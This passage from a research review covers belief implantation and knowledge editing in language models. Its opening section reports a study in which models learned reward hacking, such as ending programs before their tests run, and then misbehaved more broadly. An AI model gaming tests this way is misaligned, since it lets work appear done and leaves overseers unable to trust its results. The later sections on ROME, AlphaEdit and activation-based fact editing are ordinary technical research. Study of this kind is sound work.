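A belief should also affect how a model interprets later experience. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used this effect as a new way to measure belief. They studied *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by ending a program before any of its tests run. Models that learn to reward hack in training can start to misbehave in unrelated situations. If a prompt during training says that the hacks are acceptable, this wider misbehaviour mostly doesn't appear.

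Jose and Stastny tried to give Llama 3.3 70B the same idea in advance, using about 56,000 synthetic documents. By the usual measures they succeeded, since the model expressed the belief when asked, applied it in related contexts, defended it under challenge, and judged its own hacks more favourably. They then trained the model on coding problems with faulty tests, and it learned to hack.

The document-trained model misbehaved more than a model that learned to hack without the documents, though it should have misbehaved less if it had believed them. On a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, the document-trained model scored between 0.37 and 0.55 in four training runs, and the other model scored between 0.25 and 0.36 in five.

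The method could still influence later learning. When other documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, models that learned to hack later expressed those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that the documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one, such as the one between hacking and bad behaviour. This would also fit the difficulty of implanting egregious facts.

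These results limit what Slocum and colleagues' tests can establish, but they don't overturn the findings about ordinary facts. "Reward hacking is acceptable" is a value judgement, and the documents caused some misbehaviour in one test before the model had learned to hack. The documents may have drawn attention to the association they were supposed to weaken.

### Why an implication fails

When an edited model outputs a new fact but gets its consequences wrong, the edit may have changed only that output. The model may instead store several copies of the fact, some of which the edit missed. Or the edit may have worked, but the model failed to infer the consequences.

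If most failures came from copies of the old fact that the edit missed, the model should usually give the old answer when it fails. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures in each of three models after ROME edits, and only 20% to 27% of them gave the old answer. In the rest, the model either declined to answer, with replies such as "unknown", or produced something wrong or irrelevant. The edits had evidently disturbed the model's knowledge without updating it properly.

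He and colleagues tested the idea of copies by writing the same fact into several layers of GPT-J. A model usually works out the intermediate step of a two-step question in earlier layers and the final answer in later ones. A fact needed for the second step is therefore of little use in an early layer, because the model hasn't worked out the intermediate answer yet. When they wrote each fact into six layers instead of one, accuracy on two-step questions rose from 16.1% to 31.6%.

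This looks like support for several copies, but the breakdown suggests another explanation:

| Edited step | Correct answer | One layer | Six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A known fact about the new object | 28.3% | 23.3% |
| Second | The new object itself | 3.9% | 39.8% |

The whole gain came from questions where the model only had to name the new object that the edit had written. On a separate test, the share of neighbouring facts that the edit left unchanged fell from 76% to 17%. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the model giving the new object as its answer too often, whatever the question.

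*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) avoids this problem by testing models on questions whose answer is never the new object. For example, a model learns that someone has become a citizen of Japan and is then asked who the head of state is in that person's country, so "Japan" would be wrong. After ordinary finetuning, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters stated the new facts at least 97% of the time but answered only about 30% of these questions correctly.

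Unedited models correctly answered only 51% to 54% of the same kind of question, using facts they already knew. An edited model that misses half of the implications may therefore be no worse than a model that really knows the fact. Only the gap between 30% and just over 50% needs to be attributed to the edit.

Shi looked at the activations at the point where the question refers to "the country she is a citizen of". In Qwen2.5-7B, at the layer where the model finishes using this information, the activation was closer to the new country than to the old one in 23% of questions before the edit and only 38% afterward. Finetuning had taught the model to say "Japan", but the next step of its reasoning usually still received the old country.

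To check whether this caused the failures, Shi replaced that activation with the one the original model has when it reads the new country's name. Qwen's accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions rose to about 55%, from between 21% and 28% depending on the editing method. Substituting the activation for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The unedited model scored 51% with its own facts, so the edited model could draw the inference about as well as usual once it had the activation for the right country.

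Shi then built this into the training. Besides teaching the model to state the new fact, the method pulls the activation h for "the country of citizenship of" the person towards e, the original model's activation for the new country, by minimising

‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖².

The training included no multi-step questions, so the models were not trained on the implications they were tested on. After training, the three models answered 71%, 62% and 63% of these questions correctly. When Shi instead pulled the same activation towards the direction that makes a model say the country's name, accuracy was only 22% to 23%. This is strong evidence that the implied answers depend on a representation of the country, and that pushing the activation towards the country's name does not have the same effect.

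Even when an edit reaches that representation, it may not do so for every question. In the same tests, the model edited with AlphaEdit answered 46% to 53% of the questions correctly when they named the subject of the edited fact, but only 2% to 12% when it had to work out the subject first, as with the founder of Paisley Park Records. AlphaEdit, like ROME, ties the new fact to the subject's name, so those failures provide little evidence about whether the model could have used the fact if it had retrieved it.
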